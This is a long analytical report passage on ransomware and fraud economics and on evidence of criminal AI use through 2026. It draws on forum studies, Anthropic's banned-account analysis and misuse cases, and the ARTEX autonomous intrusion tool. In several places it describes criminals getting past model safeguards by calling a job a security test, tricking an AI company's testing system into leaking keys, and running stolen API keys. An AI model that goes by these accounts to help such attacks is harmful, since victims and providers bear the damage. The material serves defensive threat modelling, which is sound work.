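| Reports by US financial companies, 2024 | not measured | median of $155,257 |
| Coveware's cases, July to September 2026 | just over 20% | median of $400,000 |
| GuidePoint's cases, July to September 2026 | just under 21% | average of $321,000 |
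| Sophos survey, 2026, only victims with encrypted data | 48% | |

Much of the disagreement comes from who is in each sample. A corner shop that pays $5,000 to recover its files probably doesn't hire a negotiator, but its payment may appear on the blockchain. Half of the victims in Coveware's cases from April to June 2026 had more than 750 employees. The type of attack also matters. Sophos asked about encrypted data, which a victim may need back to operate. When attackers only stole data, 15% of victims paid in the same quarter, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

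The current share of ransomware victims who pay is easier to establish than the trend. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis figures in which the share fell from 63.8% in 2024 to 28.8% in 2025. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coveware had already put it at 28% in early 2024, and at 23% by the third quarter of 2025. The two companies' estimates are fairly close for recent victims but differ on how quickly the share fell. Part of the difference may come from the lists of victims that gangs publish. Some gangs repost old victims or copy them from other gangs' lists, which makes it look as though more victims refuse to pay.

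Coveware's median payment also varies widely between quarters. It rose from $140,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $325,000 in the next, and from $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026 to $400,000 in the third. These swings probably reflect which cases reached Coveware more than changes in the ransomware market. In the second quarter of 2026, the median halved while the average nearly tripled to about $1.9 million, mainly because a few law firms made very large payments to the Silent Ransom Group.

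That gang's case may also be a reason to doubt the public totals for ransomware payments. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) gives an unverified count of $207 million taken from 27 law firms in six months. That would average about $7.7 million per firm and equal a quarter of everything Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs in 2025. Either the gang exaggerated in its own records, or public estimates can miss large sums that rich victims pay quietly.

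Meanwhile, the number of claimed victims keeps growing, and reached a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

### Fraud earns more

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, of which fraud made up $17.7 billion, or 85%, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fake investments were the costliest crime on the IC3 list, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment, was second at about $3 billion.

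Ransomware accounts for only $32.3 million of the FBI's total. Spread over more than 3,600 complaints, that is at most about $9,000 each, which is implausibly low compared with any of the medians above. Security Point Break (2026) notes the FBI's own warning that many victims leave out the cost of downtime and repairs. Other victims never file a complaint. The FBI's data are useful for counting the victims who came forward, but it would be a mistake to use them to estimate what gangs earn.

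Fraud losses reported to one American agency are more than twenty times Chainalysis's worldwide total for ransom payments. An AI developer that wanted to know where criminals make their money would need to look at fraud first.

Criminals' income is a poor measure of harm, though. A 2025 cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage, roughly three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced to all gangs that year. In most frauds, the victim loses roughly what the criminal gains, whereas a ransomware gang can destroy a hundred dollars of value for each dollar it collects, or do damage and collect nothing. Income is a better guide than losses to what attackers will try next, but developers who want to prevent harm also need to know what victims lose.

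### Why most vulnerable targets escape

In 2011 Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research published *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, about a puzzle that still matters for AI. Most people on the internet have poor security, reusing passwords and ignoring updates, yet most of them come to no harm in any given year. This means that attackers don't exploit every opening they have.

Florêncio and Herley argue that an attacker who wants money needs a method that is profitable on average. Suppose that some people use their dog's name as their bank password. A thief who knows the name can empty the account. But the thief would have to discover the names of many dogs, most of which aren't passwords, and the work would cost more than the few successes bring in. An attack that works in a demonstration can therefore still lose money for someone who relies on it for income.

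For ransomware, the same reasoning can be written as:

**expected profit per target = chance of getting in × chance that the victim pays × ransom − cost of the attempt**

In a hypothetical example, a bakery and a law firm have the same security flaw. An attacker has a 50% chance of getting into either, and each would then have a 20% chance of paying a ransom. The bakery can afford $15,000 and the law firm $400,000, so an attempt brings in an average of $1,500 from the bakery and $40,000 from the law firm. If each attempt costs $4,000 in labor, the attacker loses an average of $2,500 on the bakery and makes $36,000 on the law firm. An attacker seeking profit would therefore leave the bakery alone, even though its security is just as bad.

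If an AI model cuts the cost of an attempt to $1,000, the profit on the law firm rises by only 8%, to $39,000, but the bakery becomes worth attacking, with a profit of $500. Cheaper attacks therefore change who is at risk more than how much the best targets are worth. However, an attacker with limited time would never choose the bakery while there were still law firms to attack, so the bakery is in real danger only if AI also frees up the attacker's time.

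Ransomware gangs choose different kinds of victims. In FinCEN's data for 2022 to 2024, Phobos appears in 202 incidents worth $13.3 million, and Hive in 77 incidents worth $96.3 million. Attacking large companies is not always more profitable. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) reports that Akira attacks companies of any size and keeps a large share of the market, while gangs that insist on big companies have much higher costs and get paid less often. Observers disagree about whether gangs are moving toward larger or smaller victims. The Record attributes the higher median payment in 2025 to a shift to larger victims, but Corsin Camichel, who runs the tracking service eCrime.ch, sees gangs turning to small and medium-sized firms because they expect these firms to pay faster.

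Florêncio and Herley's argument is strongest for attacks on huge numbers of people the attacker knows nothing about. It is weaker for the Silent Ransom Group, which chose its law firms individually and knew a good deal about them before it called. The argument doesn't cover attackers who aren't seeking profit, such as someone with a grudge against a particular business.

When developers test whether a model can break into some type of system, they mainly get evidence about the formula's first term, the chance of getting in.

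### What a skill is worth when it is for sale

An AI model that provides a service a criminal can already buy is worth no more to him than the price he would otherwise pay, however skilled the model appears in testing. For example, an affiliate who can buy entry to a network for $439 saves $439 if a model gets him in for free.

Even replacing a whole industry with AI can save criminals little money. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to access brokers in 2025. If free AI had replaced all of them, their customers would have saved $14 million, or 1.7% of that year's $820 million in ransoms. The true total is probably higher, because Chainalysis expects to identify more of the brokers' addresses. But some of the $14 million came from other brokers and from buyers not involved in ransomware.

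Even rare skills can be cheap compared with what they earn. In 2021 the gang Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software to steal data from more than a hundred organisations. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), an exploit for the flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and the campaign probably earned tens of millions. An AI model that found the flaw for free would have raised Cl0p's profit by perhaps a few percent.

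The fall in the price of access is a rough test of this reasoning. The average price dropped by 69% between early 2023 and early 2026, and Darkweb IQ thinks AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen passwords are part of the reason. If expensive access had been limiting the gangs' income, that income should have grown as the price fell. The number of claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, but total payments stayed flat. This is what we would expect if the price-ceiling argument is right, but it isn't proof, because too much else changed in those years, including police action and victims' willingness to pay.

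The argument applies only to people who can buy access. Brokers may refuse to deal with a beginner who has no reputation, or the first one he pays may be a cheat or a police officer. Without the model he may get no access at all, in which case the market price is a poor guide to what the model is worth to him. There is therefore still some reason to use novices as test subjects. Help with breaking in that is nearly worthless to an established affiliate could be decisive for an outsider, provided he can also carry out the rest of the attack.

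It also applies only while there is enough of the service to meet demand. A gang can hire two more competent callers at the going rate but not two hundred, as the Silent Ransom Group discovered when nine in ten of its recruits turned out to be useless. When callers are that scarce, a model that could do the work would be worth far more than the wages it saved, because the gang could take on victims it now has to leave alone.

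### The argument that AI will not transform ransomware

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl make a broader economic argument in *Beyond the Hype* (August 2026), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They argue from three premises against the common prediction that AI will open ransomware to masses of new criminals and overwhelm defenders with autonomous attacks.

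So many organisations have weak defences that a gang can keep using old methods without running out of targets.

Second, access to victims' networks doesn't limit the ransomware business. If gangs already have more ways in than they can use, a model that finds thousands of new software flaws will not produce thousands of new victims.

The third is that criminals innovate when their income falls, and seldom just because a new technology has appeared. If phishing emails still work, they send more of them. Lyne and MacColl support this with the history of ransomware. When it took off in the late 2010s, much of the software resembled banking malware that had existed for nearly a decade, but the gangs had changed their business model. They moved from individuals to organisations, which could pay more, and tailored their demands to each victim. They also specialised, built recognisable brands so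 that victims would believe their promises, and used cryptocurrency to collect the money.

They conclude from these premises that AI will improve ransomware but not revolutionise it, and that gangs are unlikely to adopt autonomous AI agents widely unless existing methods become much less profitable.

### MOVEit

Lyne and MacColl's main evidence for the second premise is a mass theft from 2023. Cl0p found an unknown flaw in MOVEit, another file-transfer program, and used it to take data relating to more than a thousand organisations at once. Cl0p had ample access, yet they cite indications that it struggled to manage so many victims.

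Coveware's estimates make it possible to compare MOVEit with Cl0p's other campaigns. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | more than 100 | close to 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100 to 150 | close to 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | about 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
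| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases | |

Cl0p had about twenty times as many victims as in the earlier campaigns but got perhaps two or three times as many payments. This fits the second premise well, since access alone brought in much less than the number of victims would suggest.

Coveware's explanation differs from Lyne and MacColl's. Many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, so they had less reason to talk to the thieves. Victims had also begun to learn that paying doesn't free them from the duty to report a breach, and that gangs often keep the data anyway. When police seized LockBit's systems in 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete. Cl0p's 2025 campaign against users of Oracle's business software also went badly, even though the stolen data was sensitive and most victims couldn't tell what was missing.

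What AI could change depends on which explanation is right. If victims refuse to pay because a promise to delete data is worthless, an AI negotiator won't persuade many of them. But if Cl0p lost money on MOVEit because it had too few people to answer thousands of victims, AI might remove that limit. Lyne and MacColl use the case to play down the danger from AI that finds software flaws, and it supports that argument, but it doesn't show that AI that handles negotiations would be less of a danger.

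### Has income already fallen far enough?

The condition in the third premise may be close to being met. In Chainalysis's figures for 2025, total payments fell by 8% while claimed victims rose by 50%. Income per claimed victim fell by about 39%, or by about a third if the total eventually grows to $900 million. Some of the claimed victims are fictitious or old, which exaggerates the fall. But Camichel also thinks attackers are working harder for less money, and Coveware writes that the methods of the early 2020s no longer bring consistent or substantial profits. Lyne and MacColl describe the current model as profitable, but by their reasoning, gangs that no longer find it profitable should now be looking for something new.

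The most noticed changes so far fit their view of innovation. The Silent Ransom Group stopped encrypting files, specialised in victims with embarrassing secrets, and sent people to their offices. Coveware expects other gangs to return to encryption, which still gives victims a stronger reason to pay, or to find other ways to make money from access. None of this needs AI, but Coveware also expects gangs to shrink their operations to save money, and a gang trying to manage with fewer people has an obvious use for software that can do their work.

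### A gang's monthly accounts

An example shows how the argument works and where it could fail. Suppose a gang attacks ten victims a month, 25% of them pay, and each payment is $300,000. The gang collects an average of $750,000 a month. It spends $5,000 per victim on access, far above the 2026 average, because it buys high-privilege access to large companies. The table excludes wages and other costs.

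| Situation | Victims a month | Share paying | Ransoms | Cost of access | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 25% | $750,000 | $50,000 | $700,000 |
| Access costs half as much | 10 | 25% | $750,000 | $25,000 | $725,000 |
| Fewer victims pay | 10 | 20% | $600,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| AI runs intrusions and negotiations | 40 | 25% | $3,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,800,000 |
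| The same, but fewer victims pay | 40 | 20% | $2,400,000 | $200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Halving the price of access saves the gang $25,000 a month. If the payment rate falls from 25% to 20%, the gang loses $150,000, six times as much. As long as the gang can handle only ten victims, Lyne and MacColl are right that better access hardly matters and that its leader should worry about whether victims pay.

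In the fourth row, access still costs $5,000, and only the amount of work the gang can do changes. AI runs the intrusions and negotiations, so the same staff can deal with forty victims, and the monthly surplus quadruples. All three premises could still be true. Access still isn't the limit, since the gang buys four times as much. The plentiful supply of victims described in the first premise helps the gang, because it can easily find another thirty.

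The conclusion therefore also assumes that people will keep doing most of the work between the break-in and the payment. Lyne and MacColl offer some evidence for this from JADEPUFFER, a 2026 ransomware case that used AI agents, in which a human still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and oversaw every stage. But this is only one case, and a better model could make it out of date within months. It also doesn't settle how much human work is left. If one person can oversee four attacks at once, the gang gets its forty victims even though none of the attacks is fully autonomous.

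The example probably overstates the AI-assisted gang's profit, because it assumes that the extra thirty victims are as rich and as willing to pay as the first ten. Other gangs would have the same software and pursue the same companies, and an AI negotiator might be worse than a person at frightening a finance director. The gang would still match its original surplus of $700,000 a month if three of its forty victims paid, a rate of 7.5%, compared with roughly 20% in Coveware's recent cases. At MOVEit's payment rate of 2.5%, only one of the forty would pay, and the gang would keep $100,000 a month, a seventh of what it made with ten victims and no AI.

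## Adoption: what criminals have done with AI so far

The gang that handles forty victims a month with AI is hypothetical. To judge how close real criminals have come to it, it helps to distinguish between talking about AI, using it, gaining from it and causing more harm with it. *Adoption* here means regular use, so a single experiment doesn't count.

A romance fraudster who asks on a forum whether a criminal chatbot is any good has only talked about AI. He starts using it when he gets an ordinary chatbot to write his messages and courts thirty people at once instead of ten. If people have become wary of machine-written flattery, he may still find only two victims a month and gain nothing. If he finds four, he gains and does more harm. Gain and harm don't always rise together, however. A fraudster who replaces his translator with AI keeps more of the money without taking more from anybody,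 while a ransomware gang could use AI to wreck twice as many networks and collect no more in ransoms.

Researchers have plenty of evidence about talk, a fair amount about use, some about harm and very little about gain.

### Two studies of criminal forums

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre maintains an archive of more than 100 million posts on criminal forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" and kept the threads that began after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That left 97,895 threads, the last of them from 10 December 2025. Not all of these threads are about AI, because words like "model" and "prompt" have other meanings and a single stray mention was enough to include a thread.

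The researchers read 3,203 of the threads by hand. They chose 300 at random and another 300 to cover the range of topics in the data. A language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding" (getting AI to write software from plain-language requests) or about hacking done the same way. About 80% of its picks were relevant, but on their own they gave a false picture, because they were mostly long discussions of AI coding and missed other, far more common uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

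The team described two scenarios for how far AI might disrupt cybercrime. In the more disruptive one, the "Stand-Alone Complex" (named after a Japanese science fiction series), one person runs a "crime gang in a box", software that does most of the work now split between brokers, coders and administrators. In the less disruptive one, "vibercrime", chatbots help more beginners get started and help coders work faster, but the business stays organised as it is now.

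Hughes and colleagues concluded that by the end of 2025 even "vibercrime" probably overstated what had happened. Experienced programmers used chatbots for things they had previously looked up, such as the meaning of an error message. Beginners got little from chatbots because they couldn't tell what was wrong when the code failed, and they could already get ready-made scripts that worked. When one forum member explained how to disguise malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that if this was the next generation, security analysts would have an easy job. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw.

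Chatbots sold specifically for crime attracted a lot of interest but little apparent use. Most of the discussion was requests for free access and speculation about the future. People who said they had built one well-known product called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" when they left the market.

Actual use of AI was heaviest in businesses with tiny profits per item, such as spam websites, low-quality e-books and romance scams. Forum posts about these schemes are among the few sources on what criminals gain from AI, and the results they describe are discouraging. E-books and similar schemes often brought in a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual editing. Owners of spam websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots that offered companionship, and a few had gone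 back to slower, more personal conversations because they could now charge more for them.

Some of the case against widespread adoption rests on what is missing from criminal forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI agents were running criminal businesses well, people on the forums would be selling the agents or writing guides to them, as happened with earlier tools. They found almost nothing of the kind. This is reasonable evidence about open forums, but discussion can also fall while use rises. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, and the researchers suspect this was because people had learned how to do it and no longer needed to ask.

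Dupont and colleagues worked with Flare Systems, a company that collects posts from criminal forums, including some invitation-only ones. They used its AI search tool to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses, and got 12,707 threads from 1 January to 31 July 2025. After checking summaries for relevance and excluding certain subjects, such as AI-generated pornography, they kept 163 conversations on 21 forums, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 people.

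The participants were increasingly curious about AI, both legal products and those made for crime. But they doubted that it worked well, and they worried about what it would do to their businesses and whether it would expose them to the police. The researchers selected only conversations about AI, so the study can't show how common such conversations are, but it is better evidence of why criminals hesitate to use AI.

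Dupont and colleagues interpret the posts using Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread. In this theory, a person hears about a new tool, forms an opinion of it, decides whether to adopt it, uses it and then confirms that it was worthwhile. Forum posts are good evidence of how people hear about tools and form opinions of them. Researchers mostly can't observe use and confirmation, although a company that runs an AI model can see part of both.

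### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used a standard catalogue of attack techniques to classify what users had asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, and recorded 13,873 instances of these techniques. Anthropic banned more accounts than this, but the study included only those with enough detail to classify the activity.

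The accounts mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two thirds (560) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the harm that resulted or could have resulted. The formula for expected harm multiplies its factors, so someone who makes no attempts causes no expected harm. Under Anthropic's scoring, a curious user who accidentally produced a self-spreading program would still get points. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to look at first, but it means a rise in scores doesn't show that harm has risen. The team also says the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

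The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rise could come from a change in behaviour or a change in who gets caught. Suppose 100 dangerous and 200 minor offenders use a model in each half-year. In the first half, investigators document 50 of the dangerous offenders and 100 of the minor ones, so a third of their sample is dangerous. They then get better at spotting serious cases, and in the second half they document all 100 dangerous offenders and 80 minor ones. The dangerous share rises to 56%, even though the offenders' behaviour hasn't changed.

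Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of their result. They also point to changes in what people asked for. Requests to look up user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and requests for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop tools fell by 12% and requests for phishing by 8.6%. This suggests a real move from preparation towards live break-ins, but the changes are modest, and investigators would have recorded the same pattern if they had become better at spotting live break-ins. The team also writes that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but percentages from a selected sample can't establish that.

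The team treats lateral movement as the best marker of a dangerous user. Accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, but some of that gap comes from the scoring, which gives heavy weight to such techniques.

The most important result for actor profiles is that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variation. If this held generally, ranking attackers by skill in a threat model would be a poor way to identify the people who put AI to the most dangerous use.

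The weak link between skill and danger may not hold among all users. Anthropic might notice an account because its owner is plainly an expert or because the requests are alarming. The sample would then include experts with dull requests and beginners with alarming ones, but few beginners with dull requests. That alone would make skill and danger look less closely related than they are among all users. The most skilled criminals may also hide better or run their own models. The finding is therefore decent evidence that skill is a poor way to sort the people a developer catches, but much weaker evidence that AI has made skill unimportant.

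### Thieves, extortionists and stolen AI accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers fewer cases in more detail, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can show what some criminals have managed to do with AI, but not how many do it. The cases involve spies, a hacktivist and a network of fake dating apps, but those of two extortion groups and a fraudulent reseller are the most useful for judging what AI does for criminals seeking money.

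Several of the extortionists were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One French-speaking operator, who also ran a shop for stolen payment card records, automatically searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them by mistake. Another affiliate broke into a software company, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers and collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In other cases, the criminals used one stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider.

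These thefts are large and may seriously harm the people whose records were stolen, but Anthropic doesn't say how much the thieves earned. One operator claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that he was also extorting. A separate, Russian-speaking criminal demanded or hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data from a single victim, but may not have received it. A gang can steal from thousands of organisations and get paid by very few, as happened in the MOVEit campaign.

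Anthropic's profit-driven cyber cases only partly support its claim that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and the Russian-speaking criminal had a history of breaking into hotel booking and financial platforms. But the French-speaking operator carelessly exposed his own server address and several of his access keys, and Anthropic writes that operators often didn't understand the systems their agents were searching. The cases show practised criminals working faster and on unfamiliar systems, and none shows a beginner becoming a successful extortionist.

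There is also no comparison with what the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm that AI makes possible and judges it by speed, scale and depth. Its investigators estimate how many skilled people an operation would otherwise have needed. These estimates are well-informed opinions, since the investigators could read the criminals' instructions to the model, but they are weaker evidence of uplift than a trial with a control group.

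The same criminals also stole access to AI models. Companies that build AI into their products connect to the model with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can use the model at the company's expense. When ShinyHunters affiliates found such keys in a victim's systems, they switched to using them for their own attacks, and used one against other organisations for about three weeks. The Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. He wanted access to an unreleased version of Claude but didn't get it.

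Some criminals steal access to AI models and sell it. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap subscriptions to Claude that secretly connected customers to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Claude logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Hughes and colleagues had already found a lively market in resold chatbot accounts, with forum members looking for cheap ways around usage limits.

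Stealing access to AI takes effort and some risk, so it is better evidence that people value AI than praise on a forum is. But it doesn't prove that AI makes crime more profitable. Many buyers of cheap access may be ordinary programmers who want a discount.

Stolen access undermines two assumptions in threat models. Testers may allow the model fewer attempts because the attacker in the profile has a small budget, but a criminal using a large company's stolen key doesn't have that limit until someone notices the bill. Safeguards that rely on knowing who the customer is may also fail, because the criminal's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

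### What 80% of ransomware could mean

The most quoted figures on criminal adoption of AI are estimates of how much ransomware involves it. A 2025 report associated with the MIT Sloan School of Management claimed that AI now enabled about 80% of ransomware. Dupont and colleagues call the claim hyperbolic and write that experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. They describe the figure as 80% of ransomware "applications", which is different from 80% of attacks because gangs may use one program a thousand times and another not at all.

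Even a percentage of attacks can mean very different things. Suppose five gangs carry out 100 attacks in a year. Four of the gangs, responsible for 80 of the attacks, have at some point used a chatbot to translate a message to a victim. AI played some part in 30 of the attacks, and 5 of those would have failed without it.

| What somebody counts | Result |
|---|---|
| attacks by gangs that have ever used AI | 80% |
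| attacks in which AI played any part | 30% |
| attacks that succeeded because of AI | 5% |

All three results could appear under the headline "AI linked to ransomware", but only the last one measures harm that AI added. The claim that 84% of ransomware attacks are linked to AI raises the same questions, and "linked" is even looser than "enabled". Readers can't use the figure to estimate uplift without a list of the attacks and a rule for what counts as a link.

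A well-documented 84% figure also exists, but it is easy to misread. Guru and colleagues report that, of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for misusing AI, 84.4% used Claude for some technique of evading defences. All of these accounts had used AI by definition, so the figure doesn't measure the percentage of attacks that involve AI.

The true percentage isn't necessarily low, either. Investigators who arrive after an attack find altered files and network records, but rarely the attacker's conversation with a model, and AI-written code can look like code written by a person. An AI company has the conversation but often can't see what happened to the victim. Measuring AI's share of ransomware properly would require matching investigators' records with AI companies' records for a representative set of attacks.

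### The rise in autumn 2026

On 3 November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reported that software companies were fixing far more flaws than before but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

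The two statements can both be true. Software companies are using AI to find previously unknown flaws. The attacks in the later announcement relied on known weaknesses, as the title of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), indicates. Attackers could be breaking in more often without exploiting many of the newly found flaws.

The NCSC attributes the rise to programs that let a language model carry out a break-in with little supervision. Security firms use such programs to test their clients' defences. The best known is ARTEX, which its developer released in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other people had copies, and a commercial version is also available. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied responsibility for crimes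 committed with ARTEX.

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, attackers had used ARTEX since at least August. In some break-ins, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one set of profit-driven attacks, criminals stole the personal information of some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. ARTEX works with many language models, and the attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese ones, partly because these had no visible safeguards when a user described the job as a security test.

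The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), dated 5 December, extends the warning to other similar programs. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general.) The notice describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. It does not name victims or give the number of incidents, as the news summary in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out.

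The clearest count comes from Japan. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose from fewer than 7 to about 52. Observers suspect that AI played a part in many of the breaches. The number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can oblige dozens of its customers to file their own. But an increase of more than seven times is too large to dismiss for that reason alone.

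Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet in early November. A later count, which ThreatRoundup takes from The Hacker News, reached 8,427 for June to late November, 7,596 of them first seen after the developer withdrew the program. The withdrawal clearly didn't stop the program spreading. But these figures don't measure criminal use, because some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, and some installations may never have been used in an attack.

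Small changes of wording also matter. According to the FBI's alert, an attack on users of a cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer organisations. In the version reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the attack resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to them. The second wording would still be accurate if every attempt had failed, whereas the first suggests that the attackers could get into all of those organisations.

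Counting an incident as an AI attack also requires more evidence than its timing. The FBI's November alert coincided with outages at Microsoft 365, several large American banks and the US aviation authority, which halted flights nationwide for hours. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged connecting any of the outages to ARTEX.

### Who is missing from the evidence

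Forum researchers, security companies, AI developers and government agencies each observe a different group of criminals, and none of them has a random sample.

| Source | What it mainly measures | Data end | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | talk, plus use and gain as forum members describe them | 10 December 2025 | closed groups and people who keep their methods quiet |
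| Dupont and colleagues | talk | 31 July 2025 | people who use AI without discussing it |
| Guru and colleagues | use, and a judgement of how dangerous it was | March 2026 | users of other models and anyone undetected |
| Anthropic | use and some harm | August 2026 | routine misuse |
| NCSC and FBI | attacks that victims or investigators noticed | November and December 2026 | quiet attacks and victims who don't report |

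The evidence probably errs in both directions. Forum members may exaggerate their success to impress others, or hide it to avoid competition. Attacks run by agents are currently "noisy", as the NCSC describes them, because the programs try many things quickly, and some ARTEX traffic contains the program's name. Investigators will therefore recognise clumsy AI attacks more often than careful ones, which could make AI attackers look less capable than they are. If investigators started searching for ARTEX after the first warnings, this autumn's rise could also look larger than it was.

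The sources also have different incentives. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have reason to present small experiments as major developments, since frightened customers buy more protection. An AI developer gains from appearing vigilant but also has reasons not to dwell on the damage its product has done. Academics aren't neutral either. Hughes and colleagues describe some predictions of catastrophic AI as "effectively science fiction", so a finding that criminals use AI in dull and limited ways agrees with what they already thought. These incentives and views don't show that anyone has misreported the facts, and it would be inconsistent to discount only the sources whose conclusions one dislikes.

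Two findings appear in several of these sources despite their different blind spots. Criminals mostly use AI for familiar kinds of attack, and people still make the business decisions. Anthropic found that humans chose the targets, reviewed the stolen material and decided how to make money from it. ThreatRoundup describes much the same division of labour in the ARTEX campaigns, where people pick the targets and supervise. The sources disagree much more about whether AI helps beginners. The forum studies found little sign of it up to 2025, while the FBI states that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets. That statement describes what the program makes possible, and the FBI doesn't say how many of the program's users were beginners.

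### Old methods at a new speed

The autumn attacks are consistent with what Hughes and colleagues observed on the forums, because ARTEX appeared seven months after the last thread they collected. They also limited their conclusion to the end of 2025 and acknowledged that an innovation might break out in 2026. But their main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic", and anyone who took that as a forecast for 2026 now has to revise the forecast.

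Some of their reasoning has held up well. They argued that criminals mostly adapt technology made by researchers and legitimate companies rather than inventing their own. ARTEX, for example, came from a security engineer who published it openly. They also suggested that new criminal uses would follow once legitimate businesses had learned to automate work with agents, and that the important changes might start outside the traditional forums.

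Hughes and colleagues' finding on safeguards has held up less well. In 2025, forum members complained that tricks for getting round the main chatbots' safeguards usually stopped working within a week. Models they could run themselves didn't have this problem but were slow and much less useful. The researchers reasonably concluded that safeguards were making misuse difficult enough to prevent large-scale use. By November 2026, the NCSC was describing cheap and capable open models as part of the cause of the rise. Safeguards on one company's model may still deter its own users, but they do little to slow an attacker whose program can switch to another model.

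The new attacks fall between the two imagined futures. ARTEX goes well beyond "vibercrime" because it carries out a break-in from the search for weaknesses to the theft of data. But it is not a gang in a box, because the criminal still has to negotiate and cash out. AI has automated much more of the technical side of the business than the commercial side, and Lyne and MacColl of RUSI expect the limits on ransomware to come from the commercial side.

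The autumn is therefore best described as a period of more and faster attacks by known methods. The NCSC writes that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools inside these programs give a typical attacker no new capability. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want, though it makes them quicker and more efficient. As a useful simplification, a developer can keep its existing profiles of criminals and assume that each criminal can do more in a day.

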